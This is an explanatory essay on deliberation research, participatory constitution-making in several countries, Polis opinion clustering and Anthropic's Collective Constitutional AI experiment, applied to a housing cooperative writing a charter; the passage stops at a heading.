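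Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the pattern on political questions with 63 citizens of Colorado. Residents of mostly liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, each in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. The working-paper version by Sunstein and colleagues adds that opinion within the groups became less diverse.

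Sunstein noted in 1999 that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the materials they receive on each issue. The Dallas groups were also mixed, while the Colorado groups were deliberately made up of like-minded people. The cooperative could easily reproduce the Colorado conditions by letting the treasurer's supporters and critics prepare their proposals in separate chats. Separate meetings may still help members who are afraid to speak in front of the other camp, but the committee should bring the camps together well before anyone drafts a clause.

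A shift towards the extreme can be reasonable. Suppose several members mildly dislike the clause taking the vote from people in arrears, and then learn that one of the eight fell behind after an accident at work. They might reasonably come to oppose it strongly. The political scientist Marina Lindell notes that people normally see moderation as the desirable outcome of deliberation, because participants with extreme opinions come to see merit in other positions. But a facilitator who treated convergence as success would push these members back towards the middle.

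### Unequal voice

Formal equality does not give everyone an equal share of the conversation. Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker studied women's voice in deliberating groups in 2012. According to Spada and Vreeland's summary in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (2013), women had substantially less voice than men, except in groups with many women and in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously.

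The second exception may occur because a majority has to listen to people it cannot outvote. Unanimity would be a hard rule for a charter, since one person out of 60 could block it. Under the cooperative's two-thirds rule, a charter needs 40 votes, so up to 20 members can be outvoted, and those who expect to be may see little point in speaking. As a compromise, the cooperative could ask small groups to seek unanimity on the list of problems the charter must address and keep the two-thirds rule for the charter itself.

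Counting turns is a crude way to detect the problem, because someone who speaks once may influence the outcome more than someone who speaks ten times. Still, a facilitator can count turns during a meeting and act on the result immediately, which it cannot do with influence.

### Talking about what everyone already knows

Groups should have an advantage over individuals because each member knows something the others do not. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups use this advantage. They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Each group collectively had enough information to identify the best candidate, but when the researchers divided his strong points among the members so that nobody knew them all, most groups chose somebody else.

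Stasser and Titus later offered a simple model of why this happens. If each person who knows a fact has a probability *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others, a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a group of five where *p* is 30 per cent, a fact that one member knows comes up 30 per cent of the time, while one that all five know comes up 83 per cent of the time. The group can therefore spend most of its time on common knowledge even if nobody hides anything.

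Reluctance can make this worse. Sunstein (2000) quotes the psychologist Patricia Wallace, who observed that members hesitate to raise information that contradicts an emerging consensus. In the cooperative, everyone knows that the roof went over budget, but probably only the board members remember approving the cost in advance. The experiments used problems with a best answer, while a charter mostly concerns questions that have none. Still, a group can hardly settle those questions well without hearing the relevant facts. Researchers have since used similar tasks to test AI facilitators.

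### When the moderator takes a side

Organisers usually address these problems by appointing a moderator, which creates a new problem. Spada and Vreeland studied what happens when a moderator expresses an opinion. They assigned the views at random, whereas earlier studies had compared moderators who happened to hold different views.

The participants were 107 students on a politics course at Yale in 2007, who were choosing their coursework and did not know they were in an experiment. They met in 24 groups of four to six, each with a graduate student as moderator. They discussed the writing requirement for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot, then did the same for the exam. The result bound the whole class. Neutral moderators read a script with no opinion in it. The others made three short statements in favor of one option, at the beginning, the middle and the end, and could nod or shake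 their heads while students spoke.

When the moderator was neutral, 83 per cent of students voted for three short papers and 17 per cent for one short paper and one long one. Support for the long paper was about 20 percentage points higher when the moderator argued for it. Students also voted on the exam format. With a neutral moderator, 94 per cent wanted a midterm and a final, and that share was about 20 points lower when the moderator argued for a single cumulative exam. Moderators had a smaller and less certain effect when they argued for the option most students already preferred, partly because few students were left to persuade.

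The moderators told the researchers that they felt paralysed by the script and unable to influence anyone. A facilitator's own impression of being neutral is therefore weak evidence that they are neutral.

Spada and Vreeland list several reasons for caution. Undergraduates may be easier to persuade than other adults, or may have seen graduate students as experts. Each biased moderator both endorsed an option and argued for it, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Whole groups received a script, and students in the same group influence one another, so the 107 votes from 24 groups probably contain less information than 107 independent votes would. Spada and Vreeland did not adjust for this, on the grounds that they had formed the groups at random.

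They nevertheless suspect the effect is larger in many real processes than they estimated. At weekly meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada had seen moderators interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda to suit themselves and warn participants that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

Other research they review points mostly the same way. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe, where organisers assigned moderators at random, differences between moderators accounted for over a third of the variation in results. A laboratory experiment found that moderators with more apparent expertise had more influence. But a study that compared active and passive moderators, none of whom expressed a view, found no robust difference in participants' opinions. Another study found that people thought a procedure was fairer when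 it had a neutral moderator. The evidence is therefore stronger against moderators who reveal a preference than against those who are merely active.

It also complicates the Dallas results. Spada and Vreeland point out that the laboratory groups that polarized had no moderators, while deliberative polls do. Professional moderators are often trained in conflict resolution and may unintentionally favour agreement, which could explain some of the difference. More than 90 per cent of the Dallas participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but they would probably notice a moderator openly endorsing a view sooner than one who tended to smile when people compromised.

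### Requirements for a facilitator

Each of these findings asks something of a facilitator, whether a person or an AI system:

1. Mix the groups, and put each camp's arguments in front of all of them. Like-minded groups in Colorado became more extreme, while mixed groups in Dallas with a balanced briefing mostly moved closer together.
2. Keep members' positions private until the discussion is over. Asch's subjects gave answers they could see were wrong when everyone else had. An AI facilitator that displays a running tally of opinion would recreate that pressure.
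3. Offer everyone a first turn before anyone takes a second. Yale groups with this rule gave the less popular writing option about 17 points more support, whatever the moderator said, though the rule made no significant difference on the exam. The research on women's voice gives a further reason to watch who speaks.
4. Before the discussion, ask each member privately what they know that others may not. This raises the chance that a fact known to one person comes up at all. Software is well suited to the task, since it can put the question to 60 people in an evening.
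5. Accept a story, a fear or a frank statement of interest as a contribution. This follows from the revised norms more than from any experiment.
6. Reveal no preference, even in small ways. Three short statements and some nodding were enough at Yale. A text-based system can nod by calling one comment "a great point" and merely thanking the next person.
7. Claim no expertise on the matter under discussion, and tell members that a facilitator can sway them. Apparent expertise increases a moderator's influence, and Spada and Vreeland recommend a warning because research on persuasion finds that it can help people resist.
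8. Avoid putting one facilitator in charge of every group. Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning moderators at random, partly because their biases may then offset each other. Twelve copies of the same model are likely to share a bias, so the committee would need different models, or people in some of the groups.
9. Survey members privately before and after, and compare groups that had different facilitators. Without a comparison, nobody can separate the facilitator's influence from the effect of the discussion.

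The cooperative can meet the last requirement only roughly. Its 60 members make 12 groups of five, half as many groups as at Yale, where the clearest effects were about 20 points. If its facilitator shifted opinion by five points, the cooperative would almost certainly miss it by comparing six groups with the other six. A shift of that size is three votes in a ballot that needs 40 to pass. A developer whose system runs hundreds of meetings could detect such a bias, so the committee should ask whether the developer has looked for one and what it found.

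## What participatory constitution-making has achieved

Iceland, Ireland, Mongolia and Chile have all asked ordinary citizens to help change a national constitution, on a far larger scale than the experiments with small groups. These cases can show where such processes fail and whether better facilitation might have helped, but not how well an AI facilitator would do, because most of this happened before today's chatbots existed.

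### Iceland

After the banking collapse of 2008, many Icelanders wanted to replace a constitution that dated from 1944. In November 2010 about 950 people, most of them picked by lot, spent a day discussing the values a new one should express. Voters then elected 25 people to write it, from more than 500 candidates. Sitting members of parliament could not stand. The Supreme Court annulled the election because of flaws in the voting procedure, so parliament appointed nearly all the winners to a Constitutional Council.

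Iceland's constitutional council posted its drafts online as it wrote them and invited comments, largely through social media. *The Citizen Initiative in Chile's constitution-making (2021–2023)* (Soto Barrientos, Suárez and Alemparte, 2025) reports that it received about 3,600 comments from a population of 320,000. After four months the council approved its text unanimously. In a referendum in October 2012, two-thirds of voters supported using the text as the basis for a new constitution, though only about half the electorate took part. The vote was advisory, and any change to the constitution needed the approval of two successive parliaments with an election in between. Parliament went into the 2013 election without voting on the draft, and the next government dropped it.

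The public had some influence on the council. *When Does Public Participation Make a Difference?* (Hudson, 2018) compared the online proposals with the successive drafts and found that nearly one in ten had changed the text, mostly in the articles on rights. But the council lacked a link to parliament. Excluding sitting members of parliament probably made the council more attractive to voters who were angry with politicians, but it also left few people in parliament with any stake in the result.

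### Ireland

Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens selected by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. Its Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and a chair. Parliament set most of the questions for both bodies. Over a series of weekends, members heard from experts and campaigners, discussed the questions in small groups with trained facilitators and voted on recommendations by secret ballot. The public could also send in submissions, and the assembly received more than 12,000 on abortion.

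As Soto Barrientos and colleagues note, the government was free to ignore the recommendations. It put some of them to referendums, which Ireland requires for any constitutional amendment. In 2015, 62 per cent of voters approved same-sex marriage, and in 2018, 66 per cent voted to remove the constitutional ban on abortion. But voters heavily rejected the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, and most of its other recommendations never reached a referendum.

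A later assembly recommended replacing the constitution's passage on women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government weakened this to a promise that the state would "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024 almost three-quarters of voters rejected the amendment. They may have had many reasons, but some campaigners for carers opposed it because it committed the state to so little.

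The Irish successes were amendments on single yes-or-no questions that the governing parties were willing to put to voters, so they are weaker evidence about how to write a whole constitution.

### Mongolia

A 2017 Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before parliament considers a constitutional amendment. In the poll of April 2017, 669 participants discussed proposals from parliament's preparations. The results went to parliament as advice.

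Parliament alone decided the outcome. In November 2019, after two years of bargaining, it passed amendments that strengthened the prime minister and limited the president to a single six-year term. It kept the single-chamber parliament and the direct election of the president, as the participants had come to prefer. This doesn't prove that the poll influenced parliament, because many politicians also had their own reasons to keep those institutions. The poll did at least present informed opinion to the people who could act on it, which Iceland's council never managed to do.

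### Chile's first attempt, and a way to read 265,000 answers

Chile has tried three times since 2016 to replace the constitution it inherited from the dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. President Michelle Bachelet began with a consultation of more than 200,000 people. Many met in groups of 10 to 30, chose from printed lists the values, rights, duties and institutions that mattered most to them, and briefly explained their choices in writing. Bachelet sent a draft to Congress days before she left office in 2018, and her successor did not pursue it.

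The consultation produced almost 265,000 written responses. *Measuring constitutional preferences* (Cruz, Elkins and colleagues, 2023) used software to classify them, starting from a list of several hundred topics that a research group, the Comparative Constitutions Project, uses to catalogue constitutions. A program called an encoder converts each topic description and each response into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share no words. "Nobody should have to sell their house to pay for an operation" should therefore end up near the topic of health care.

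The software treats each list as a vector and measures the angle θ between two vectors. A common similarity formula is 1 − θ/π, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. The researchers count a match when the score passes a cut-off. Martin reports in *Constitutional Cherry-Picking* that Cruz and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.7 for constitutional texts, which on this formula allows an angle of up to 54 degrees. He chose 0.6 for his own study of constitutional debates, which allows up to 72 degrees. A lower cut-off finds more relevant passages but also more irrelevant ones, so someone has to check a sample by hand.

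This method is good at showing which topics people want a constitution to address. It can apply the same analysis to every response, rank the topics raised, and identify any that the existing constitution leaves out. Martin cites the study as evidence that participants in consultations tend to concentrate on accessible subjects such as rights and duties. Drafters might conclude that they need to ask separately about courts or the powers of the president, and explain why these matter.

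The counts do not record what people wanted done about a topic, or why. A demand to abolish private pensions and a demand to protect them would both count towards social security. The number of responses also differs from the number of people, since one response could come from a group of thirty. The printed lists influenced what people wrote about, and everyone who responded had volunteered. To learn people's reasons, someone has to read the responses under each topic or ask the people who wrote them.

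### Chile's convention and council

Mass protests in Chile in 2019 reopened the question of whether to replace the constitution. In a 2020 referendum, 78 per cent of voters backed a new one, and in 2021 voters elected a convention of 155 members. Heiss and Suárez-Cao (2024), in *Constitution-Making in the 21st Century*, describe it as highly inclusive. It had nearly equal numbers of men and women, 17 seats for indigenous peoples and many independents from social movements, and left-leaning members dominated it.

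Anyone could use a digital platform to propose an article for the constitution, and a proposal that collected 15,000 signatures from at least four regions had the same standing in the convention's debates as one from an elected member. Soto Barrientos and colleagues call this the first use of such an initiative in writing a new constitution. Martin reports that people submitted 6,105 proposals, of which 77 reached the threshold, and that the convention also held 1,719 public hearings. The convention had one year to consider this input and draft the constitution.

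How much influence the proposals had is disputed. The convention's president, María Quinteros, announced that 91.5 per cent of those that qualified had influenced the debate. She counted the 49 per cent that the convention had approved at least in part, plus rejected proposals that shared ideas with the draft. But a convention member could have had the same idea independently. Staff of the convention's participation secretariat publicly contradicted her, and its head said she had misrepresented the proposals' effect on the text. Soto Barrientos and colleagues find a measurable effect on both this draft and the next one, but overlap with a text is weaker evidence than a record of who changed which clause and why.

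The most popular proposal, with 60,850 signatures, defended Chile's private pension system. The convention's majority rejected it outright, and one member called it an ideological trap. The rejection made it easy for opponents of the draft to argue that the convention listened selectively, although a convention is entitled to reject popular proposals and 60,850 people are a small fraction of the electorate.

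In September 2022, 62 per cent of Chilean voters rejected the convention's 388-article draft. Heiss and Suárez-Cao give several reasons, including a smear campaign, unpopular provisions on indigenous rights and the convention's inability to turn the protesters' demands into clear proposals. They also point to the electoral rules, which made voting voluntary in the election of the convention but compulsory in the referendum on its draft. Turnout rose from about 43 per cent to about 86 per cent, so millions of people judged the work of a body they had taken no part in choosing.

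Party leaders took control of the next attempt. They agreed on 12 principles in advance, and Congress appointed a commission of 24 experts to write a first draft and a smaller committee to rule on disputes. Voters elected a 50-member council to revise the draft. This time the right won enough seats to change it without the left. In December 2023 about 56 per cent of voters rejected that text too.

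The second defeat makes it harder to blame the first on amateurs or too much participation. The two processes differed in almost every respect, but in both, one political camp could write the text without the other's agreement and then needed the support of a much wider public.

### Evidence from many countries

Four famous cases can't show what participation does in general. A 2009 review by Tom Ginsburg, Zachary Elkins and Justin Blount, *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, found much speculation about the effects of different procedures but relatively little evidence. International organisations were already recommending public participation by then.

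In *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. Democracy improved after 62 of them and stayed the same or declined after 70. Countries with more participation tended to become more democratic, and participation during drafting had a much larger effect than participation at ratification. But the measure of participation in drafting covers freely elected assemblies as well as direct input from citizens, so the result doesn't show that a questionnaire or an online forum helps. Governments that let people take part may also be more willing to democratise in the first place. Abrak Saati compared participatory processes in *The Participation Myth* (2015) and found no clear link between how much people took part and how democratic their countries became.

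Hudson's later book, *The Veil of Participation* (2021), gives reason to doubt that participation often improves the text. He traced public input in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland and found that it rarely had much effect. Strong parties arrive with their own programmes and have little room for public suggestions, while weaker parties, or a council with no parties, are more responsive. South Africans sent in about two million submissions, far more than Icelanders did, but disciplined parties negotiated South Africa's constitution. However, Iceland's experience suggests that a text written without parties may lack the backing it needs to pass in parliament.

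Egypt shows that a large volume of public comments does not guarantee political agreement or a lasting constitution. In 2012 its constituent assembly put drafts on an official website where people could comment and vote on articles. Soto Barrientos and colleagues report more than 650,000 comments from over 68,000 participants. Meanwhile, Islamists and their opponents in the assembly stopped negotiating, and many of the opponents walked out. Voters approved the constitution that December, with turnout of about a third. Seven months later the army removed the president and suspended the constitution.

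Participation could also make people more willing to accept a constitution, regardless of its effect on the text, but the findings are mixed. According to the research Martin reviews, taking part increased support for the constitution in Tunisia but not in Uganda. Survey experiments in six countries suggest that people respond more to signs of a fair process, such as visible efforts by drafters to address public submissions, than to participation itself. A facilitator can help produce those signs by reporting back to the public, though drafters could also stage them.

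### Drafters who choose the input that suits them

In Martin's data on 300 national constitutions that came into force between 1974 and 2021, 40.3 per cent involved some public consultation. The share rose from about 36 per cent in the 1980s to 58 per cent in the 2010s. Of the 121 consultations, 74 took place in autocracies. Only 11 gathered views both before and after a draft was published, which people would need to see whether anyone had listened the first time.

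In democracies, established parties were unlikely to consult when they had little control of the body approving the constitution, and very likely to when they had full control. Parties new to power tended to consult either way. The estimates are imprecise, since only 84 of the constitutions came from democracies, but they fit Martin's view that politicians use consultation to build support for what they already want.

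To see how drafters use public input, Martin examined the floor debates of Chile's 2021–22 convention and of Cuba's National Assembly in December 2018. He searched the transcripts for key phrases and sentences with similar meanings, then sorted every reference to public input by purpose. The ideology scores below are for Chilean speakers, and negative scores are left-wing.

| Purpose of the reference | Chile | Median ideology of speakers in Chile | Cuba |
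|---|---|---|---|
| Report results or next steps | 320 | −0.31 | 75 |
| Criticise the consultation | 198 | −0.07 | 7 |
| Praise the consultation | 154 | −0.37 | 36 |
| Support a proposal | 107 | −0.48 | 27 |
| Raise an issue | 82 | −0.42 | 6 |
| Oppose a proposal | 36 | 0.54 | 13 |

In Chile, the left mostly cited the public in support of its proposals, and the right cited the public against them. Martin calls this cherry-picking, but the numbers alone do not quite prove it. The Chilean public was itself divided, so much the same pattern would appear if each side honestly quoted its own supporters. Speeches in a full session are also partly for show and reveal little about what changed members' minds in committee. The rejected pension proposal and the inflated claim of influence are better evidence that members cited the public selectively.

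The Cuban case is clearer. The government reported 133,681 meetings and 1.7 million comments, and members of the commission that had drafted the text made 139 of the assembly's 164 references to the consultation. By the official count, 12,264 comments asked for direct election of the president. The commission refused, and one member argued that Cuba had already lived through such elections before the revolution. The draft also had a clause that would have opened the way to same-sex marriage. It drew 192,408 comments, mostly hostile, and the commission withdrew it and left the issue to a later family law. The clause drew nearly sixteen times as many comments as there were requests for direct election, which might justify treating the two demands differently. But the government never published the minutes of the meetings, so nobody outside it can check the figures. The commission's leading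 spokesman conceded that the meetings had recorded objections to an article without asking who supported it.

An AI facilitator can correct that kind of recording error by asking about support and opposition in the same way, but it can't make a ruling party give up control of the presidency. Faster software might make selective use easier, since a drafter who can search a million comments in seconds will find some that agree with him. The remedies are mostly rules that hold people accountable for the public input they leave out.

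### Hungary in December 2026

Hungary is now deciding how to write a new constitution. On 4 December 2026, the government of Péter Magyar invited comments on a bill setting out the procedure. Under the bill, the government would write the text and a 40-member Constitution-Making Body would comment on it, according to Portfolio's *Nyilvános az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026). The government would have to give detailed reasons for ignoring any of the body's proposals. Parliament's constitutional committee would then review the text and could add proposals before parliament voted. A confirmatory referendum would follow.

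The government party would nominate ten members of the body, the parliamentary opposition six, and parties without a parliamentary group four. Civic organisations concerned with the rule of law, democratic values or fundamental rights would nominate seven, and legal and academic institutions the other thirteen. No seats are reserved for citizens chosen by lot. 444's opinion piece *Itt van kilenc lépés* (2026) had proposed a randomly selected assembly in September, along with national forums and repeated rounds of consultation.

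For now, the public can comment on the procedure. Infostart's *Kérdőíven és e-mailben is véleményezhető az alkotmányozás folyamata* (2026) describes a long government questionnaire that asks how people want to take part, what might prevent them and how they should be able to track their proposals. People can also comment by e-mail. The deadline is 15 January 2027, justice ministry staff are to summarise the responses by 30 January, and parliament could pass the law in February. The body's meetings and documents would be public. Molnár's *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* (2026) reports that Magyar has said every municipality could hold a forum if there is demand, and that he expects the whole process to take about a year.

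Six weeks is much longer than the government allowed for its previous consultation. In June it announced an amendment to the present constitution, the Fundamental Law, on a Monday and stopped taking comments that Saturday, according to Népszava's *Alaptörvény-módosítás* (2026). Asking about the procedure first also follows the advice to involve people while they can still affect the agenda. The referendum raises a legal question, because the Fundamental Law does not allow referendums on its own amendment. The constitutional lawyer Péter Stánicz replies in Infostart's *Az alkotmány nem dönthet el minden társadalmi kérdést* (2026) that an entirely new constitution can set the conditions for its own adoption.

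News reports on the bill mention no role for AI. Infostart says only that ministry staff will summarise the comments. This is weak evidence that they will do it unaided, since they could sort thousands of replies with a language model without journalists hearing of it. In August a government commissioner, Márk Radnai, announced a separate project called Közhang, a consultation platform that a private non-profit company will run. Frank (2026), in *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot*, reports that it is meant to turn people's opinions into common positions, possibly with the help of AI. Neither Infostart nor Molnár connects Közhang with the constitution. If the government did use such a tool in the constitutional process, Hungarians would need to know who wrote its instructions and whether they could see the comments behind each common position. In Chile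 and Cuba, researchers used the language software described above to study the process afterwards.

### Failures of facilitation and failures of power

Good facilitation is meant to solve some of the problems these processes had. Chile's convention spent its first months arguing about procedure, then tried to run a dozen forms of participation at once, some of which never took place. It began consulting indigenous peoples only two months before it ended. Felipe Mena, a right-wing member of its participation commission, complained that fewer mechanisms would have worked better, and he was probably right. Software could have sorted proposals more quickly, shown people what had happened to theirs and explained draft articles in plain language. In Ireland, somebody could have taken the government's weaker wording on care back to the assembly's members before the referendum.

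Facilitation might also have helped with the pension dispute. The signatories may have wanted to keep private pension companies, or they may mainly have feared that the state would take their savings. A facilitator could have asked them which it was, and the convention could have protected their savings without agreeing to keep the companies. But the majority would still have needed a reason to listen, because it had the votes to go ahead without the right. Ignorance of public opinion was not the main obstacle, since polls had shown for months that the draft was in trouble.

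Other failures were beyond any facilitator's control. Iceland's parliament used its power to let a draft lapse. Egypt's factions stopped bargaining, and then the army intervened. In Hungary, the duty to give reasons will make it more embarrassing for the government to ignore advice, but the government will still control the drafting. The best time to deal with this kind of power is at the start, when organisers can ask those with the final say what they would accept and get them to commit publicly to a vote. Ireland's governments and Mongolia's parliament made roughly this kind of commitment, although neither promised to agree with the result.

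The housing cooperative has no parliament above it, so its position is closer to Chile's than to Iceland's. If 25 of the 60 members come to the meetings and are all happy with the charter they produce, they still need 15 votes from neighbours who were not there. The committee should show those neighbours the disputed clauses while it can still change them, and ask what would make them vote no.

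## From many statements to a list of principles

The cooperative's questionnaire asked about two principles, and large majorities endorsed both. The committee would learn more by letting members write the statements themselves and seeing which ones both the treasurer's supporters and critics accept. Polis, an open-source web application, does roughly this. Facilitators in Taiwan used it to work out rules for Uber, and in 2023 the AI company Anthropic used it to collect principles for a chatbot's constitution.

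### How Polis works

An organiser starts a Polis conversation with a broad question, such as "What should our charter say about the shared channels?", and usually adds a few seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Members submit their own short statements, ideally with one idea in each. They see other people's statements one at a time and vote agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that they left out replies so that individuals could not easily drag a conversation off topic.

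The software picks the next statement partly at random, but it favours statements that are new, that people tend to agree with, or that help show who votes alike. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, the software favours a new statement over an evenly divided one with twenty votes by about ten to one. A statement that gets little early agreement tends to reach fewer people, so the software influences the result before anyone looks at it.

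The votes form a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each member and a column for each statement. Polis enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If a member has not voted on a statement, Polis fills in the average of the other members' votes on it.

If there are 100 statements, each member's votes are a point in a space with 100 dimensions, too many to picture. Polis uses a method called principal components analysis to find the direction in which members differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. In the cooperative, the first direction would probably run from free posting to protection from harassment. The two directions become the axes of a flat map on which every member has a place.

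Filling in missing votes with averages pulls people who voted only a few times towards the middle of the map. To compensate, Polis drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and moves the others outwards, so a member who voted on a quarter of the statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would otherwise be. Small and colleagues call this correction somewhat ad hoc.

Finally, Polis sorts the people on the map into groups, using a method called k-means clustering. The program places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries this with two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups.

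The 2015 Uber conversation had 1,238 participants and 98 statements after moderation and the seven-vote rule. Small and colleagues report that participants split into two groups, one for Uber and one against. Both groups supported fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. The group against Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but accepted that taxi service could be better. A survey with fixed questions might have included only the claim about manners and recorded a disagreement.

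The groups are less certain than they look on the map. In Taiwan, the first direction captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the second 6.2 per cent. Polis forms its groups from the map, so more than two-thirds of the variation had no effect on them. Because the software never tries a single group, it reports at least two even where there is no real divide. *It Takes Three to Converse* notes that the right number of groups can be hard to choose even in the best circumstances. It also says that Polis starts each calculation from the results of the previous one, so the same votes might produce different groups if they arrived in a different order.

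Polis also needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, according to Small and colleagues, so a cooperative of 60 would be just large enough to use it. The committee should switch off the live map until voting ends to keep members' positions private.

### The formula for consensus

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-aware consensus. For each group, it divides the number of agree votes plus one by the number of votes plus two, and it then multiplies the results for all the groups:

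score = product over all groups of (agree votes + 1) / (votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a member of that group would agree. Adding one to the numerator and two to the denominator makes the estimate one half when nobody in the group has voted, and stops a few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

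To illustrate the formula, suppose a larger cooperative has 100 members who all vote on every statement, and Polis sorts them into groups of 60 and 40. Statement X would let members post about officers as often as they like. Statement Y would allow criticism of officers but limit each member to one post a day, whatever the subject.

| Statement | Agree, group of 60 | Agree, group of 40 | Total | Score |
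|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 57 | 8 | 65 | 58/62 × 9/42 ≈ 0.20 |
| Y | 37 | 25 | 62 | 38/62 × 26/42 ≈ 0.38 |

X has more support overall, but Y scores clearly higher on the formula because a majority of each group accepts it. A committee that wants a charter both groups can accept should start from Y. However, the score does not predict the result of a vote. If this cooperative also required approval from two-thirds of all members, both statements would fall short.

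The formula rewards support across groups and gives small and large groups equal weight. It also favours statements too vague for anyone to oppose. "Members should treat each other with respect" would score higher than both X and Y, though it doesn't settle whether the treasurer's critic may post again tomorrow. A statement that matters a great deal to one group but irritates the other ranks near the bottom.

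A minority gets this protection only if the clustering places it in a group of its own. Suppose that 8 of the 100 members are behind on their charges, 5 in the larger group and 3 in the smaller, and that everyone else agrees with a statement that such members should lose their vote. The statement scores 56/62 × 38/42, or about 0.82, more than twice as much as Y, although all 8 members it would harm oppose it. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 80 per cent support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.41 with four, so scores from different conversations are not comparable.

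*Community by Design* (2025) calls the metric largely ad hoc but its aim crucial. It prefers the approach of Community Notes, the social network X's system for adding context to posts. Community Notes estimates where each rater and each note stand on a single political spectrum, then scores the note in a way meant to remove the effect of partisanship. This method has a firmer statistical basis, but a single spectrum might suit the cooperative poorly if some members care mainly about a separate channel for complaints.

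A list can also be poor even if every statement on it scores well, because the top ten might all be versions of the same idea. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) therefore evaluates the selection as a whole, on criteria that include representing people in proportion to their numbers, covering the range of views and avoiding repetition. The committee could make a rough check by hand by looking for members who agreed with nothing on the shortlist.

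### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic was training its chatbot, Claude, on a constitution that its employees had put together. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tested whether the public could supply one instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. An earlier Anthropic post of the same title lists the judgment calls that the staff made, which organisers of such projects seldom publish.

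The staff first defined the public as American adults. A survey company recruited 1,002 of them to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, which its tools did not cover. The staff also admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants without this filter had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans knew of ChatGPT. But the filter required much more than knowing of ChatGPT, so people with little interest in AI were probably missing.

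The staff wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. At least nine of the 75 principles in the final text keep the wording of a seed, including those against torture and against threatening or aggressive responses. Huang and colleagues think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because participants' statements soon outnumbered them, but this overlap gives some reason for doubt. Participants did vote for the ideas in those nine principles and might have proposed them anyway, but early statements on Polis also tend to collect more votes.

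Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Both accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.) The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements under criteria set in advance and kept 275. Many of the others were duplicates or nonsense, but some made real proposals. For example, moderators rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report it. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it meant that nobody voted on whether an AI system ought to report its users.

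Polis divided the participants into two groups. The median statement scored 0.70 on the consensus formula, and the staff had to choose a cut-off. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They wanted a text of similar length because they knew their training method worked with one. If Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, the public would have appeared to agree on about half as much.

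*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. The cut-off of 0.723 was much stricter than a simple majority, though. If the two groups agreed with a statement equally, it needed about 85 per cent agreement in each, and no statement could pass with less than about 72 per cent in either. The objection still holds for minorities scattered across both groups, like the members in arrears.

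Next, three people each merged similar statements on their own, then settled their differences by consensus. The staff merged them partly so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had typed it. Anthropic is not sure this choice was right and concedes that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better. The staff then reworded each statement as an instruction to choose between two responses, the form the training method uses.

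| Participants' statement | Principle in the final text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be respectful | Choose the most respectful response | A standard became a comparison |
| The AI should never be harmful to anyone (merged with a similar statement) | Choose the least harmful response | A ban became a preference for less harm |
| The AI should show concern for all, not inject its opinion, and stick with facts (merged with a similar statement) | Choose the response closest to facts rather than opinion | "Concern for all" disappeared |

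None of these edits looks like an attempt to change the result, and the training format required some of them. But small losses add up across 75 principles, and the participants never saw the final text or voted on it as a whole.

It is also hard to say whose edits they were. The news site Democracy Technologies reported in 2023 that, according to co-founder Saffron Huang, the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside organisation, had kept editorial control of the whole process. But the 2024 paper's list of contributions shows that two employees of Anthropic, the developer, worked with two people from the project to turn the statements into principles. The project may still have made the final decisions.

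Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles next to the company's 58. About half the ideas overlap. The public text puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes good behaviour than forbids bad behaviour. It has no principle on whether the common good should come before individual liberty. Participants had voted on a statement in favour of each, but neither won agreement across the two groups.

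### How the public model behaved

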